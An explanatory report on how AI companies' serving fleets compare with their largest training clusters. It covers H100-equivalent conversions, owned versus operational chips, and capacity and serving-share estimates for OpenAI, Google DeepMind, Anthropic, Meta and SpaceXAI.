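# How AI companies' serving capacity compares with their largest training clusters

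## What are a serving fleet, a training cluster and a coherent run?

Modern AI models run on accelerators, chips built for the matrix multiplications that make up most of a model's arithmetic. The best known are Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs). Google designs its own chip, the TPU, and Amazon designs the Trainium. Companies use these chips partly for research and development (R&D compute), which covers experiments, generating training data, and training, the process that produces a finished model. They also use them for inference, which means running a finished model to answer requests. Inference for users and customers is called serving. A company's serving fleet is all the accelerators it devotes to serving, across all locations.

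Most of the world's AI capacity belongs to a few very large data-center owners, called hyperscalers: Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and, in some counts, Oracle. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs from such companies, while SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, relies mainly on the data centers of its parent, SpaceX. The size of a firm's largest training cluster roughly indicates the largest model it can train, but the firm may be able to assemble a larger cluster from chips that now serve users. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI's computing supply, assumes that firms can switch chips in this way in *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training*, which argues that AI labs should spend about equally on training and inference.

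### Why training needs close connections and serving does not

A language model is a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and training adjusts them repeatedly. *When Scaling Fails* (2026), a paper on networks in GPU training, describes one round, or step. Each group of chips runs a different portion of the training data through the model (the forward pass), then works back through the model to calculate how each parameter should change to reduce the error (the backward pass). The results are called gradients. The groups then combine their gradients, usually through an operation called all-reduce, which adds them up and returns the total to every group. The groups update the parameters only after this, and none can start the next step until all of them have finished the current one.

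In *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, Meta engineers Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026) put a normal training step at very large scale at about 20 seconds. The chips exchange much more than gradients during each step, because a frontier model does not fit on one chip. In Meta's design, thousands of GPUs hold one working copy of the model, called a replica, and pass intermediate results to each other throughout the step.

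The chips in a training run wait for one another, so one slow connection slows the whole job. *TRANSIT* (2026), a paper on running training jobs across fewer servers, reports that cutting one server's network connection from 400 to 100 gigabits a second halved the speed of a 16-server job. Failures do more damage. Salpekar and colleagues estimate that 100,000 GPUs will have a failure every 18 minutes, or roughly every 54 steps. If each failure restarts the whole job, which takes up to 10 minutes, the chips do useful work only 44% of the time. Meta's method restarts only the replica containing the broken part while the others keep running, which raised the useful share to 80%.

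To serve a model, a company loads a complete copy onto a small group of chips, perhaps one server or one rack (Nvidia's NVL72 rack holds 72 GPUs). Each group answers its own requests without exchanging data with the other copies. *LLM inferencing* describes two stages of work on each request. Reading the user's prompt is limited mainly by how fast the chip calculates. Writing the answer, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, is limited by how fast the chip can read its own memory. Some operators therefore run the two stages on different GPUs.

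*All About Transformer Inference*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, explains that serving, unlike training, is constrained by latency, the time a user waits. Distance adds very little to that wait. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* estimates that a signal takes about 12.5 milliseconds to travel from Texas to New York, while a model takes something like 10 seconds to write a 1,000-word answer. Self-driving cars and AI-driven video games may need data centers nearby, but a company can serve a chatbot from dozens of places, wherever it finds power and chips.

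### Sites, clusters and runs

A site is one data-center campus. Epoch AI's database of large AI data centers groups buildings into one site if they are near each other (usually less than 10 km apart) and share a hardware owner or an operator. Epoch notes that these buildings "may or may not be networked together". A training cluster is a set of accelerators connected so that they can work together on training one model. A site may hold one or more training clusters, and may also serve users.

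Much of the literature uses the word "cluster" more loosely. Epoch AI's *GPU Clusters Documentation* (2025) applies it to any large collection of accelerators on a continuous campus. Only some of these have the high-bandwidth links that Epoch requires of an "AI supercomputer", so a reported cluster of 200,000 GPUs could be a campus where no single job can use them all.

A cluster can also span several buildings. According to Salpekar and colleagues, one with more than 100,000 GPUs inevitably does, and Meta joins nearby buildings into one network. A message takes 7 times as long between racks in the same zone of a building as between two GPUs in the same rack, 15 times as long between zones, and 30 times as long between buildings. Meta therefore keeps each replica inside one building, where its chips can communicate constantly, and sends only the gradient exchange across the longer links.

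A coherent run is a single training job in which all the chips work on the same model and keep exchanging updates. A company can run many smaller jobs side by side on one cluster, and the largest run is often much smaller than the cluster that hosts it. Meta, for example, built a cluster of 100,000 H100s in late 2024, but the largest run it disclosed in 2025 used 32,000.

In principle, a coherent run could also span distant sites. In late 2025, Epoch AI expected training at a single site to remain the norm for the next two years, partly because links between sites add points of failure. It was far from certain of this, because using several locations makes it easier to tap spare electricity.

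### The H100-equivalent

Firms use different chips, so a plain count of them says little. Analysts convert to H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of Nvidia H100 GPUs that would have the same peak speed on 8-bit numbers. The formula in Epoch AI's *Methodology* amounts to this:

H100e = number of chips × (peak 8-bit speed of one chip ÷ 1,979 trillion operations a second)

Amazon's Trainium2 performs 1,299 trillion such operations a second, about 0.66 times the H100's 1,979 trillion, so 100,000 Trainium2 chips count as about 66,000 H100e. Each GPU in Nvidia's GB200 performs about 5,000 trillion and counts as 2.53 H100e.

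Two mistakes in the conversion can each double an estimate. The first is dividing a speed quoted "with sparsity" by one quoted without it, which makes a chip look twice as fast as it is. Nvidia usually quotes speeds with sparsity, a best case that assumes the chip can skip many zeros in the data. On that basis, its data sheet gives the H100 3,958 trillion operations per second rather than 1,979 trillion. The second mistake is miscounting GB200s, because the name strictly refers to a "superchip" containing two GPUs. In Epoch AI's experience, industry sources that report a number of GB200 NVL72 chips usually mean single GPUs, but the reader has to check.

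Companies sometimes disclose electrical power instead of chip counts. The relevant figure is IT power, which is the power the computing equipment can draw, excluding cooling and other overhead. The whole facility typically needs 1.2 to 1.4 times as much. The chip figures in the table come from Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), and dividing them gives the last column.

| Chip | H100e per chip | IT power per chip | H100e per megawatt of IT power |
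|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 1.00 | 1,453 W | about 690 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 0.66 | 871 W | about 750 |
| Nvidia GB200 (one GPU) | 2.53 | 2,090 W | about 1,210 |

A gigawatt of GB200s provides about 1.75 times as many H100 equivalents as a gigawatt of H100s, so anyone who converts power into computing capacity has to guess the mix of chips.

H100e measures a chip's theoretical speed and leaves out other features, most clearly memory. Nvidia's H200 has the same 8-bit speed as the H100, so it counts as 1.0 H100e. But it has 76% more memory and 43% more memory bandwidth, and it writes answers materially faster where memory is the limit, according to *NVIDIA H200 SXM* by SemiAnalysis, a research firm that benchmarks chips. AMD's MI300X counts as 1.32 H100e but has 2.4 times the H100's memory, according to SemiAnalysis' *MI300X vs H100*. A serving fleet full of such chips can do more for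 users than its H100e total suggests.

The choice of 8-bit numbers also matters. Most frontier training uses them, as far as Epoch AI can tell, but serving more often uses 4-bit formats, which are less precise but faster on chips that support them. Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the GB200, supports them, but the H100 and H200 do not. IFP, a Washington think tank, estimated the American lead over China in AI compute produced in 2026, assuming no chip exports and no smuggling, at 21 times using Blackwell's 8-bit performance and 49 times using its 4-bit performance.

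H100e also doesn't measure the speed of the links between chips. Inside an H100 server, eight chips exchange data at 450 gigabytes a second each. Between servers, each chip has 400 gigabits (50 gigabytes) a second, a ninth as much (both speeds are from SemiAnalysis' *Chip Specifications*). An operator that expects only to serve small models can spend less on the links between servers, but 100,000 H100e connected that way cannot handle the same training runs as 100,000 H100e in a training cluster.

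Software is the hardest part to quantify. *MI300X vs H100 vs H200 Benchmark Part 1* (Patel, Nishball and Knuhtsen, 2024) reports on five months of testing AMD's MI300X for training. On specifications, the chip should have had a huge advantage over Nvidia's H100 and H200, but those figures did not represent its real performance. AMD has had almost two years since then to improve its software, so the size of that gap is out of date, but specifications are still an unreliable guide to real performance.

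H100e is a unit of computing speed, while researchers measure the size of a training run by its total FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on numbers with a decimal point. A run's total FLOP equals the peak speed multiplied by the running time and by utilisation, the share of peak speed that the job achieves.

### Owned, rented, operational and assigned

The question "How many chips does the firm have?" can mean at least four things, and confusing them causes errors as large as any from converting to H100e.

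Ownership is the most common basis for published figures, but it is often the least useful one for AI developers. When a lab uses a cloud company's chips, Epoch AI's *FAQ* on chip ownership assigns them to the cloud company. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore appear to own almost no chips, although both rent enormous amounts of capacity. Since May 2026, Anthropic has rented all of Colossus 1, a SpaceX data center near Memphis. Adding a list of chip owners to a list of chip users would count those chips twice, once under SpaceX and once under Anthropic. Epoch AI keeps separate datasets for chips sold, owned and used, and launched the last of these with *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

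Chips are also sold some time before they start running. Vendors book a sale when they deliver to their immediate customer, which may be a server assembler, and the servers must still reach a data center and be installed. Epoch AI assumes a lag of between half a quarter and two quarters. When a fleet is growing quickly, the last few months of deliveries make up a large part of it, so many of its chips may not be running yet. Epoch AI's central estimate is that 69% of the accelerators Google owned at the end of 2025 were operational, meaning installed and running, with a plausible range of 55% to 88%. Announced campus sizes can also overstate working capacity, because campuses open in stages and companies tend to announce the final size.

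When Epoch AI says that a developer "uses" a number of chips, it means that the chips are operational and available to the developer, though some may be idle at any moment.

Even a firm's operational chips do many jobs. Meta runs recommendation systems for posts and ads on a large part of its accelerators, and Google rents many of its own to outside customers. Their AI labs get only the rest, which they divide between serving and R&D, and the firms rarely publish the split. Outsiders often do not know who uses a particular site or how much of it they use.

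Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to Anthropic's models through their own cloud services, and Microsoft does the same with OpenAI's. Epoch AI counts the chips behind these services as part of Anthropic's capacity, because Anthropic pays for them, but leaves Microsoft's out of OpenAI's. It estimates that this choice could change either developer's total by 10% to 25%. The choice matters even more for whether serving and research chips can be pooled, because a developer may be unable to move chips in another company's service to research.

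### The serving-to-cluster ratio

A firm's serving-to-cluster ratio is its serving capacity divided by the capacity of its largest training cluster, both in H100e and at the same date. For example, a hypothetical firm with 1,000,000 H100e in operation might use 500,000 to serve users and have 200,000 in its largest training cluster. Its ratio would be 2.5, meaning that the chips serving users have 2.5 times the peak speed of the largest cluster. The ratio doesn't measure whether the serving chips could train a model together, since they might be spread across thirty sites, be of four incompatible types, and be partly under another company's control.

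The ratio is easy to get wrong. Suppose the firm has taken delivery of 1,400,000 H100e, of which 400,000 are not yet running. Applying the 50% serving share to deliveries gives a serving fleet of 700,000 and a ratio of 3.5 instead of 2.5. Mistaking a campus with two separate clusters of 200,000 for one cluster of 400,000 gives a ratio of 1.25. The ratio also depends on the date, because clusters grow in jumps. If a new cluster of 500,000 opens next month and the serving fleet stays the same, the ratio drops to 1.

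The two quantities can also overlap, since companies may serve users from their largest clusters when they aren't using them for a big run. If 100,000 of the invented firm's 500,000 serving H100e are in its 200,000 H100e cluster, the fleet and cluster together total 600,000 H100e, not 700,000.

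## How much accelerator capacity does each firm have?

Chip makers had sold about 20 million H100e of AI accelerators by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), and five American companies owned most of them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google owns the most, with about 5 million H100e, or roughly a quarter of the world total. TPUs make up almost 4 million of that (3.1 to 4.5 million). The table gives the estimates for all five companies.

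| Owner | H100e owned, end of 2025 | Main chips |
|---|---|---|
| Google | about 5.0 million | its own TPUs (3.7 million), Nvidia (1.2 million) |
| Microsoft | just under 3.5 million | mostly Nvidia, some AMD |
| Amazon | about 2.5 million | Nvidia and its own Trainium |
| Meta | about 2.3 million | Nvidia (1.8 million), AMD (0.5 million) |
| Oracle | just over 1 million | mostly Nvidia |

The five totals add up to about 14.3 million H100e. Epoch AI calculates that the five firms had 71% of the world's capacity in the fourth quarter of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024. The calculation stops at the end of 2025 because the figures for early 2026 were not yet final. Epoch AI leaves out the chips that Microsoft and Meta design themselves, because the two companies make far fewer of them than Google and Amazon make of theirs.

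The remaining owners have much less capacity. CoreWeave, the largest of the cloud companies that specialise in AI, had about 780,000 H100e running at the end of 2025 and perhaps another 70,000 waiting for power. SpaceXAI's two campuses near Memphis, Colossus 1 and Colossus 2, held about 550,000. Chinese companies had bought just over 5% of the world total through official channels, and Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought another 300,000 to 1.6 million H100e into China in 2024 and 2025.

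These are estimates of purchases. Epoch AI assigns every TPU to Google and every Trainium to Amazon. Nvidia's chips are harder to assign because Nvidia does not publish how much each customer buys. It does report that large cloud companies, which Epoch AI takes to mean Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle, brought in about half of its data-center revenue for most of 2025. Combining this with analysts' estimates gives Microsoft about 21% of Nvidia's data-center revenue, Meta 13%, Amazon and Google 9% each, and Oracle 7% to 8%. Hyperscalers pay 5% to 10% less per server than smaller clouds, so Epoch AI estimates they received 3% to 6% more chips than their share of revenue implies.

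These numbers involve a lot of judgement. Analysts put Meta's share at about 11% in 2024, but Epoch AI raised it to 13% for 2025. At 11%, Nvidia's chips would have made up a shrinking part of Meta's capital spending that year, which is hard to believe when AI was driving that spending up quickly. Most of the analysts' figures date from 2024 or early 2025, so Epoch AI adjusted them for the rest of 2025 using Nvidia's disclosures and the firms' capital spending. The shares for earlier years are even less certain, and Epoch AI singles out most hyperscalers' shares before 2024 and Oracle's before 2025 as especially uncertain.

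### Capacity by developer

These owners often don't use the chips themselves, so Epoch AI separately estimates the operational capacity available to each developer for research, training and serving combined.

| Developer | H100e in use, December 2025 (median) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
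| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million |

The intervals come from Monte Carlo models, which draw many random values for each uncertain input and calculate a total from every draw. Each interval covers the middle 90% of these totals. Epoch AI (2026) acknowledges some guesswork in choosing the input ranges, so the intervals partly reflect its researchers' judgement. They are too wide to show whether OpenAI or Google DeepMind had more capacity.

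SpaceXAI's interval is the narrowest because SpaceX, now a publicly traded company, has disclosed much about its data centers. Colossus 1 had 200,000 GPUs of Nvidia's Hopper generation (the H100 and H200) and 30,000 of the newer Blackwell generation, or about 276,000 H100e. The first phase of Colossus 2 added 110,000 GB200s, or about 278,000 H100e. Rented capacity and smaller sites probably added about 60,000 more. The main uncertainty is whether part of Colossus 2's second phase was already running in December. Epoch AI puts the chance of this at one in three and gives a slightly higher median, 635,000.

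### OpenAI's capacity, from power and from spending

Of the five firms, only OpenAI has disclosed its capacity over time as electrical power. It reported 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Converting these figures into chips requires deciding what the gigawatts measure and which chips draw the power.

Epoch AI gives a 90% chance that the figures refer to IT power. If they refer to whole facilities, including cooling, less of the power would go to the chips, and OpenAI would have had just over 1 million H100e at the end of 2025, which seems surprisingly low.

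The method estimates OpenAI's chip mix from Nvidia's sales. OpenAI mostly rents Nvidia GPUs on contracts lasting several years, so chips that join the fleet stay in it. The power OpenAI adds each year should therefore go to roughly the same mix of chips that Nvidia sold that year, allowing for installation time. Suppose Nvidia sold a million H100s drawing 1,500 watts each and a million older A100s drawing 1,000 watts each. H100s would account for 60% of the power, so if OpenAI added 100 megawatts, 60 would go to H100s and 40 to A100s, enough for 40,000 chips of each type. An A100 counts as about 0.32 H100e, so the 100 megawatts would provide about 53,000 H100e.

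By the end of 2025, the model has 1.48 Hopper GPUs in OpenAI's fleet for every Blackwell GPU. A reader can reproduce the result approximately from these figures:

- 1.48 Hopper GPUs at 1,453 watts and one Blackwell GPU at 2,090 watts draw about 4,240 watts together.
- Their combined speed is 1.48 + 2.53 = 4.01 H100e, which works out at about 945 H100e per megawatt.
- 1,900 megawatts × 945 gives about 1.8 million H100e.

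The full model gives 1.74 million, because it also includes some A100s and the chance that the power figures cover whole facilities.

The same method gives 103,000 H100e for the end of 2023 and 386,000 for the end of 2024. From the end of 2023 to the end of 2025, OpenAI's computing capacity grew about 17-fold while its power grew 9.5-fold. Capacity grew faster than power because newer chips raised the fleet's average from about 515 H100e per megawatt to about 920.

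The second method starts from money. OpenAI reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. A full year's spending understates the fleet at the end of the year, because a company that is growing this fast pays for far fewer chips in January than in December. The model therefore estimates the rate of spending at the end of December and divides it by the cost of renting one H100e for a year:

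H100e = annual rate of spending ÷ (price per H100e-hour × 8,760 hours)

Epoch AI's median by this method is 1.64 million H100e, with an interval of 1.14 to 2.41 million. If spending grew steadily by a factor of 2.4 a year, it had reached about $24 billion a year by the end of 2025, and the median implies a price of about $1.70 per H100e-hour. At $1.50 an hour, the same spending would pay for 1.86 million H100e, and at $2.00, 1.39 million.

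The two methods use different evidence, so their agreement for 2025 is reassuring. But for 2024, the spending method gives 506,000 H100e, about 30% more than the power method, although the intervals overlap. Epoch AI's published estimates use the power method because OpenAI disclosed its power at specific dates, while the spending method requires inferring a year-end rate from annual totals.

Neither result is likely to include the chips Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for its own customers. OpenAI has less of a claim to those chips than it once did, because it stopped receiving a share of Microsoft's revenue from this service after the two companies renegotiated their agreement in April 2026.

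### From chips sold to chips running

The estimates for Google and Meta start from purchases, so they need a correction for the installation lag. Epoch AI assumes that the number of chips now running equals the number the company owned one lag earlier, most likely about a quarter. Google owned 4.98 million H100e at the end of 2025, of which an estimated 3.42 million were running (2.62 to 4.55 million). The other 1.6 million or so nearly equal OpenAI's whole fleet. Meta owned 2.31 million, of which an estimated 1.72 million were running.

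There is little direct evidence on how long the lag lasts. CoreWeave said in May 2025 that it needed about three months between receiving hardware and earning money from it, and by late 2025 it had cut this to weeks. Problems with a new chip can lengthen the lag. In early 2025, overheating racks reportedly delayed many GB200 installations by months. Applying a single delay to every chip can also mislead. If two-thirds of chips waited a year and the rest were used immediately, a model that delayed every chip by a year would leave out the third of the past year's purchases already in use.

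The fleets are growing so quickly that small changes in the assumed lag between sale and operation change the totals a lot. In May 2026, Epoch AI applied a one-quarter delay to Google and got about 4 million H100e running, roughly 600,000 more than its September estimate. The difference is about the size of SpaceXAI's entire fleet. Of the 20 million H100e sold worldwide, about 16 million would be running with a one-quarter delay and about 12 million with a two-quarter delay.

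The five developers' medians add up to 6.1 million H100e, which is 38% of 16 million and 51% of 12 million. The 51% figure is probably too high, because a longer delay would also reduce the estimates for Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs. Epoch AI concludes that the five probably had less than half of the world's operational capacity. The rest goes to Google's and Meta's recommendation systems, smaller AI developers, companies running openly available models, and non-language uses such as video and biology.

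### Dividing up Google's and Meta's fleets

Knowing how many chips Google has running does not settle how many Google DeepMind can use. Alphabet, Google's parent company, has said that about half of its machine-learning capacity went to Google Cloud in 2025. Google Cloud rents chips to outside customers, but it also runs Gemini, DeepMind's family of models, for businesses. Epoch AI estimates that DeepMind's models took 35% of the cloud half and that DeepMind's research and consumer products took 57% of the other half. DeepMind's overall share is then:

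0.5 × 35% + 0.5 × 57% = 46%

Applying this share to 3.42 million H100e gives about 1.58 million. The share could plausibly be anywhere from 32% to 67%, which is the main reason DeepMind's interval in the table is so wide.

The 35% comes mostly from a comparison with competitors. Google probably sold less AI to businesses than Anthropic or OpenAI did in 2025, and Anthropic probably used under 1 million H100e for all its inference, so business use of Gemini should have needed less than that. The evidence for the 57% is weaker. Alphabet spent $16.8 billion in 2025 on a budget line that is mainly shared AI research, only a little less than OpenAI's $19 billion of research and development expenses. But Google's advertising business, which is about as large as Meta's, also needs accelerators for recommendations.

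SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepMind's training used about 40% of Google's total capacity, which fits poorly with these figures. If Google Cloud used half, only 10% would be left for everything else, including AI answers in Google Search and the systems that select ads. At least one of the two figures must be wrong or measure something different.

For Meta, Epoch AI assumes in the model that Meta Superintelligence Labs gets about 52% of the running chips, with a range of 33% to 81%, and then adds about 90,000 rented H100e. The 52% is based on analysts' estimates that the split between recommendation systems and frontier AI was roughly even in 2025. Epoch AI calls the range "vibe-sy". Meta has said that most of its 2025 capital spending would go to its core business, but that includes spending unrelated to AI, so it does not establish the labs' share of the chips.

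### Anthropic's capacity, from a competitor's estimate

The main evidence for Anthropic's capacity is an OpenAI memo to investors, which put it at about 1.4 gigawatts at the end of 2025. OpenAI had an interest in making its competitor look small, so Epoch AI allows for anything from 1.0 to 1.9 gigawatts. The model assumes that Amazon's Trainium2 draws about half of Anthropic's power, with Nvidia GPUs and Google TPUs drawing the rest. Trainium2 provides fewer H100e per megawatt than Nvidia's newer chips, so Anthropic's fleet averages 865 H100e per megawatt, which gives 1.19 million H100e. Raising Trainium2's share of the power from 20% to 80% lowers the estimate only from 1.3 million to 1.11 million.

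Anthropic looks smaller relative to OpenAI by spending than by power. It reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing in 2025, about 42% as much as OpenAI, but had about three-quarters of OpenAI's power, according to the memo. Anthropic may have added most of its capacity late in the year, and it probably pays less for Trainium chips and TPUs than OpenAI pays for Nvidia chips. The companies may also count their costs differently.

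Chip counts from Amazon support the higher figure. Amazon had deployed 1.4 million Trainium2 chips by early 2026, about 920,000 H100e. Anthropic then said, in a post on its expanded agreement with Amazon, that it was using more than a million of them. These alone would equal over 650,000 H100e and draw about 0.9 gigawatts. The model's assumptions imply about 820,000 Trainium2 chips at the end of 2025, which is plausible for a fleet that passed a million a few months later.

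### One data center, two entries: Colossus 1

SpaceX's lease of Colossus 1 to Anthropic is unusual because SpaceX also develops AI and competes with Anthropic. Epoch AI's table of the largest AI data centers lists SpaceXAI as the owner of Colossus 1 and Anthropic as its user.

Anthropic agreed in May 2026 to pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 for capacity in both Colossus 1 and Colossus 2, at a reduced price for the first two months. Either company can end the agreement with 90 days' notice. These terms are in SpaceX's S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the public, as quoted by the software developer Willison (2026).

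Colossus 1 provides about 280,000 H100e, often rounded up to 300,000, which would increase Anthropic's December 2025 fleet by nearly a quarter. Epoch AI estimates that SpaceX had about 1.4 million H100e in mid-2026, of which Anthropic's use of Colossus 1 left about 1.1 million for SpaceXAI, or fewer if Anthropic's part of Colossus 2 is large.

SpaceX has also agreed to rent 110,000 GPUs to Google, the world's largest owner of AI chips, for $920 million a month from October 2026. It has a smaller deal with Reflection AI, a startup. The GPUs rented to Google are probably Blackwells, which would provide about 280,000 H100e at about $4.50 per H100e-hour. In August 2025, SemiAnalysis's surveys of three-year rental contracts pointed to prices of $1.30 to $1.60.

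At 2025 prices, Anthropic's $1.25 billion a month would pay for over 1 million H100e from SpaceX, most of the capacity at the two campuses. At Google's price, it would pay for about 380,000, equal to all of Colossus 1 and roughly 100,000 from Colossus 2. Anthropic and Google may pay different prices, but the second estimate fits much better with what SpaceX had available. Estimating capacity from spending worked well for OpenAI in 2025, when most capacity came under long contracts at similar prices. It is less reliable for 2026, when firms signed some leases at far higher prices.

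### Growth in 2026

The computing power that chip makers sell each quarter grew about sixfold during 2023, after ChatGPT's release, and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. At that rate it doubles every nine months. There are signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a pause between generations of chips. Nvidia had not recorded any sales of its next generation, Rubin, by the end of its July quarter.

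Total capacity roughly tripled in 2025. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts the latest annual growth at 2.6 times. If that rate held for all of 2026, chip makers would have sold about 50 million H100e by the end of the year.

TPUs account for a growing part of this. Broadcom, which makes TPUs for Google, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, with a combined speed of 2 million H100e, double that of the second quarter. Shipments over the two quarters total about 3 million H100e, compared with the 3.7 million Google had accumulated by the end of 2025.

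Counting all of these chips as Google's would overstate what Google owns from 2026 on. SemiAnalysis reported that Google would begin selling TPU systems to outside customers, including Anthropic, which wanted at least a million TPUs. By the time of CRN's trade-press report *Broadcom Q3 Results*, Broadcom was installing 1 gigawatt of TPUs for Anthropic, and Anthropic (2026) has signed for several more gigawatts from 2027.

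Anthropic's agreement with Amazon covers up to 5 gigawatts of Trainium capacity, and Anthropic expects nearly 1 gigawatt of Trainium2 and Trainium3 to come online by the end of 2026.

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, about three times as much as in 2025. Some outside forecasts put OpenAI and Anthropic at 5 to 6 gigawatts each by December 2026. Epoch AI infers from these forecasts that their H100e capacity would roughly quadruple in a year, because newer chips do more with the same power. Fourfold growth would take OpenAI to about 7 million H100e by the end of 2026. That figure is an extrapolation, and Epoch AI has not published a formal forecast of either company's fleet for that date.

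OpenAI's total will also be harder to calculate from power. The method assumes that almost all of its chips come from Nvidia, which was reasonable for 2025. Since then, OpenAI has agreed to use AMD and Trainium chips, and Broadcom has begun shipping the first chip that OpenAI designed for itself.

Anthropic's spending has grown about fourfold a year, compared with threefold for OpenAI's, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, or close to $40 billion a year. At $1.70 per H100e-hour, the price implied by OpenAI's spending in 2025, that would pay for about 2.7 million H100e, more than twice Anthropic's fleet at the end of 2025. At the price Google is paying SpaceX, it would pay for only about 1 million. Anthropic's average price is probably nearer $1.70, since many of its chips are Trainiums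 and TPUs, but total spending alone is not enough to determine how much its fleet has grown.

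## How much of that capacity serves users, by the firms' own accounts?

The best evidence comes from Anthropic, which has published figures in a share-sale filing from which outsiders can work out how much of its computing bill goes to customers. For OpenAI there are only press reports about its internal accounts. Google has disclosed one relevant percentage, Meta has made general remarks about its priorities, and Microsoft and Amazon have described how they allocate new chips without giving amounts. Each estimate below therefore has a grade for the evidence on how the firm divides its chips:

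- "Good" means that the company filed the underlying figures with a regulator.
- "Fair" means that journalists or analysts reported internal figures that fit the other evidence.
- "Weak" means that the split is an inference from partial disclosures.
- "Guess" means that nobody has published a recent figure to work from.

The grades do not cover the size of each fleet, which has its own margin of error.

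### OpenAI: from under a third to about half

Epoch AI, working from press reports, estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute and $2 billion on inference in 2024, so inference took a little under 30% of the total. For 2025, Epoch AI puts R&D compute at about $8 billion, half of the $16.3 billion that OpenAI reportedly spent on cloud computing, which leaves about the same amount for inference. Inference spending therefore roughly quadrupled in a year, while R&D compute spending grew by about 60%.

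Multiplying each year's serving share by OpenAI's fleet at the end of that year gives about 110,000 H100e for serving in December 2024 and 870,000 in December 2025. The 2025 figure may be low, because the even split is an average over the year and the serving share was rising. A straight line through the two yearly averages reaches about 60% by the end of December 2025. But a large training run late in the year would have pushed the share down, so a range of 40% to 60% seems reasonable for the end of 2025.

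OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025 leaked to the journalist Ed Zitron, and the Financial Times verified them. According to Cape Fear Advisors, in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, they list $13.07 billion of revenue and $34 billion of costs. Research and development cost about $19 billion, and the remaining $15 billion or so includes inference, the cost of running the models for customers. Inference could have cost $8 billion, but these totals don't confirm that figure.

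According to the same accounts, about 81% of OpenAI's cost of revenue (the cost of delivering the product to customers) went to Microsoft. Some of that may have been for things other than computing, such as a share of OpenAI's revenue, but most of OpenAI's serving in 2025 probably ran in data centers that Microsoft supplied.

Free users matter more for OpenAI than for Anthropic. Sacra's *Anthropic*, a profile by a private research firm, puts ChatGPT at more than 1 billion weekly users in August 2026, and many of them pay nothing. Epoch AI splits OpenAI's whole compute bill into two halves, so one of them must include free use, presumably inference.

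Greg Brockman forecast that OpenAI would spend $50 billion in 2026, but there is no breakdown of that total. If OpenAI spends that much and keeps dividing it evenly, it will spend about $25 billion on inference, three times as much as in 2025. The share spent on inference could change a lot in one year, as it did between 2024 and 2025.

### Anthropic: at most a third

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on October 26, reports that the company spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, up from $2.33 billion a year earlier. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books on what it costs to build* (2026) reports the same figures. Anthropic does not publish a direct split between training, research and serving, but Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates one from how the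 company books its costs.

| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All compute and infrastructure | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion |
| Serving paying customers, at most | $1.02 billion (44%) | $2.38 billion (27%) |
| Free use of Claude, at most | $0.12 billion (5%) | $0.64 billion (7%) |
| Training, research and internal use, at least | $1.20 billion (51%) | $5.93 billion (66%) |

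The amounts for paying customers are Anthropic's reported cost of revenue, which can include expenses other than compute, so they are upper limits on what it spent on compute to serve those customers. Tom's Hardware estimated the free-use figures. The last row is the total minus the other two.

The free-use ceiling is probably much too high. The Decoder's *Anthropic is betting on an audacious leap* (2025) reported that Anthropic expected to keep 50% of its 2025 revenue after server costs for paying users, and 47% after server costs for all users. Free users would then have added 6% to the cost of serving paying users (3 cents on every 50). The same calculation gives about 8% for 2024 and 9% for Anthropic's 2028 projection. At 6% to 9%, free use would have cost $140 million to $210 million in the first half of 2026, and all serving would have taken 28% or 29% of compute instead of 34%. The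 projections may have been off, though, since Anthropic kept only about 12% of its revenue after serving costs in the first half of 2025.

Anthropic's revenue grew 14-fold between the two half-years, but the cost of serving paying customers grew only 2.3-fold. Better efficiency and a shortage of chips could each explain part of the gap. The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that "customer demand exceeds available compute", and Tom's Hardware suggests that this shortage held down serving costs. If so, 27% is the share Anthropic chose to give its customers, who would have used more. Over the same period, its spending on training, research and internal use grew about fivefold.

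Anthropic amended its filing on November 2 to add the third quarter. Compute and infrastructure cost $9.86 billion that quarter, more than in the whole first half, and $18.8 billion in the nine months to September, according to Sacra. About $5.0 billion of the quarter's total was for capacity on short-term commitments. That capacity "currently costs significantly more" than comparable capacity on multi-year contracts, according to the amendment, quoted in Rijo (2026), *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*.

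Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic buys short-term capacity when demand exceeds its contracted capacity. If all $5.0 billion went to serving customers, serving would have made up at least half of the third-quarter bill. If Anthropic split the extra capacity among its workloads in the usual proportions, serving's share would have stayed near a third. Anthropic runs its chips as one shared pool, so the rental contract does not show which workload used them.

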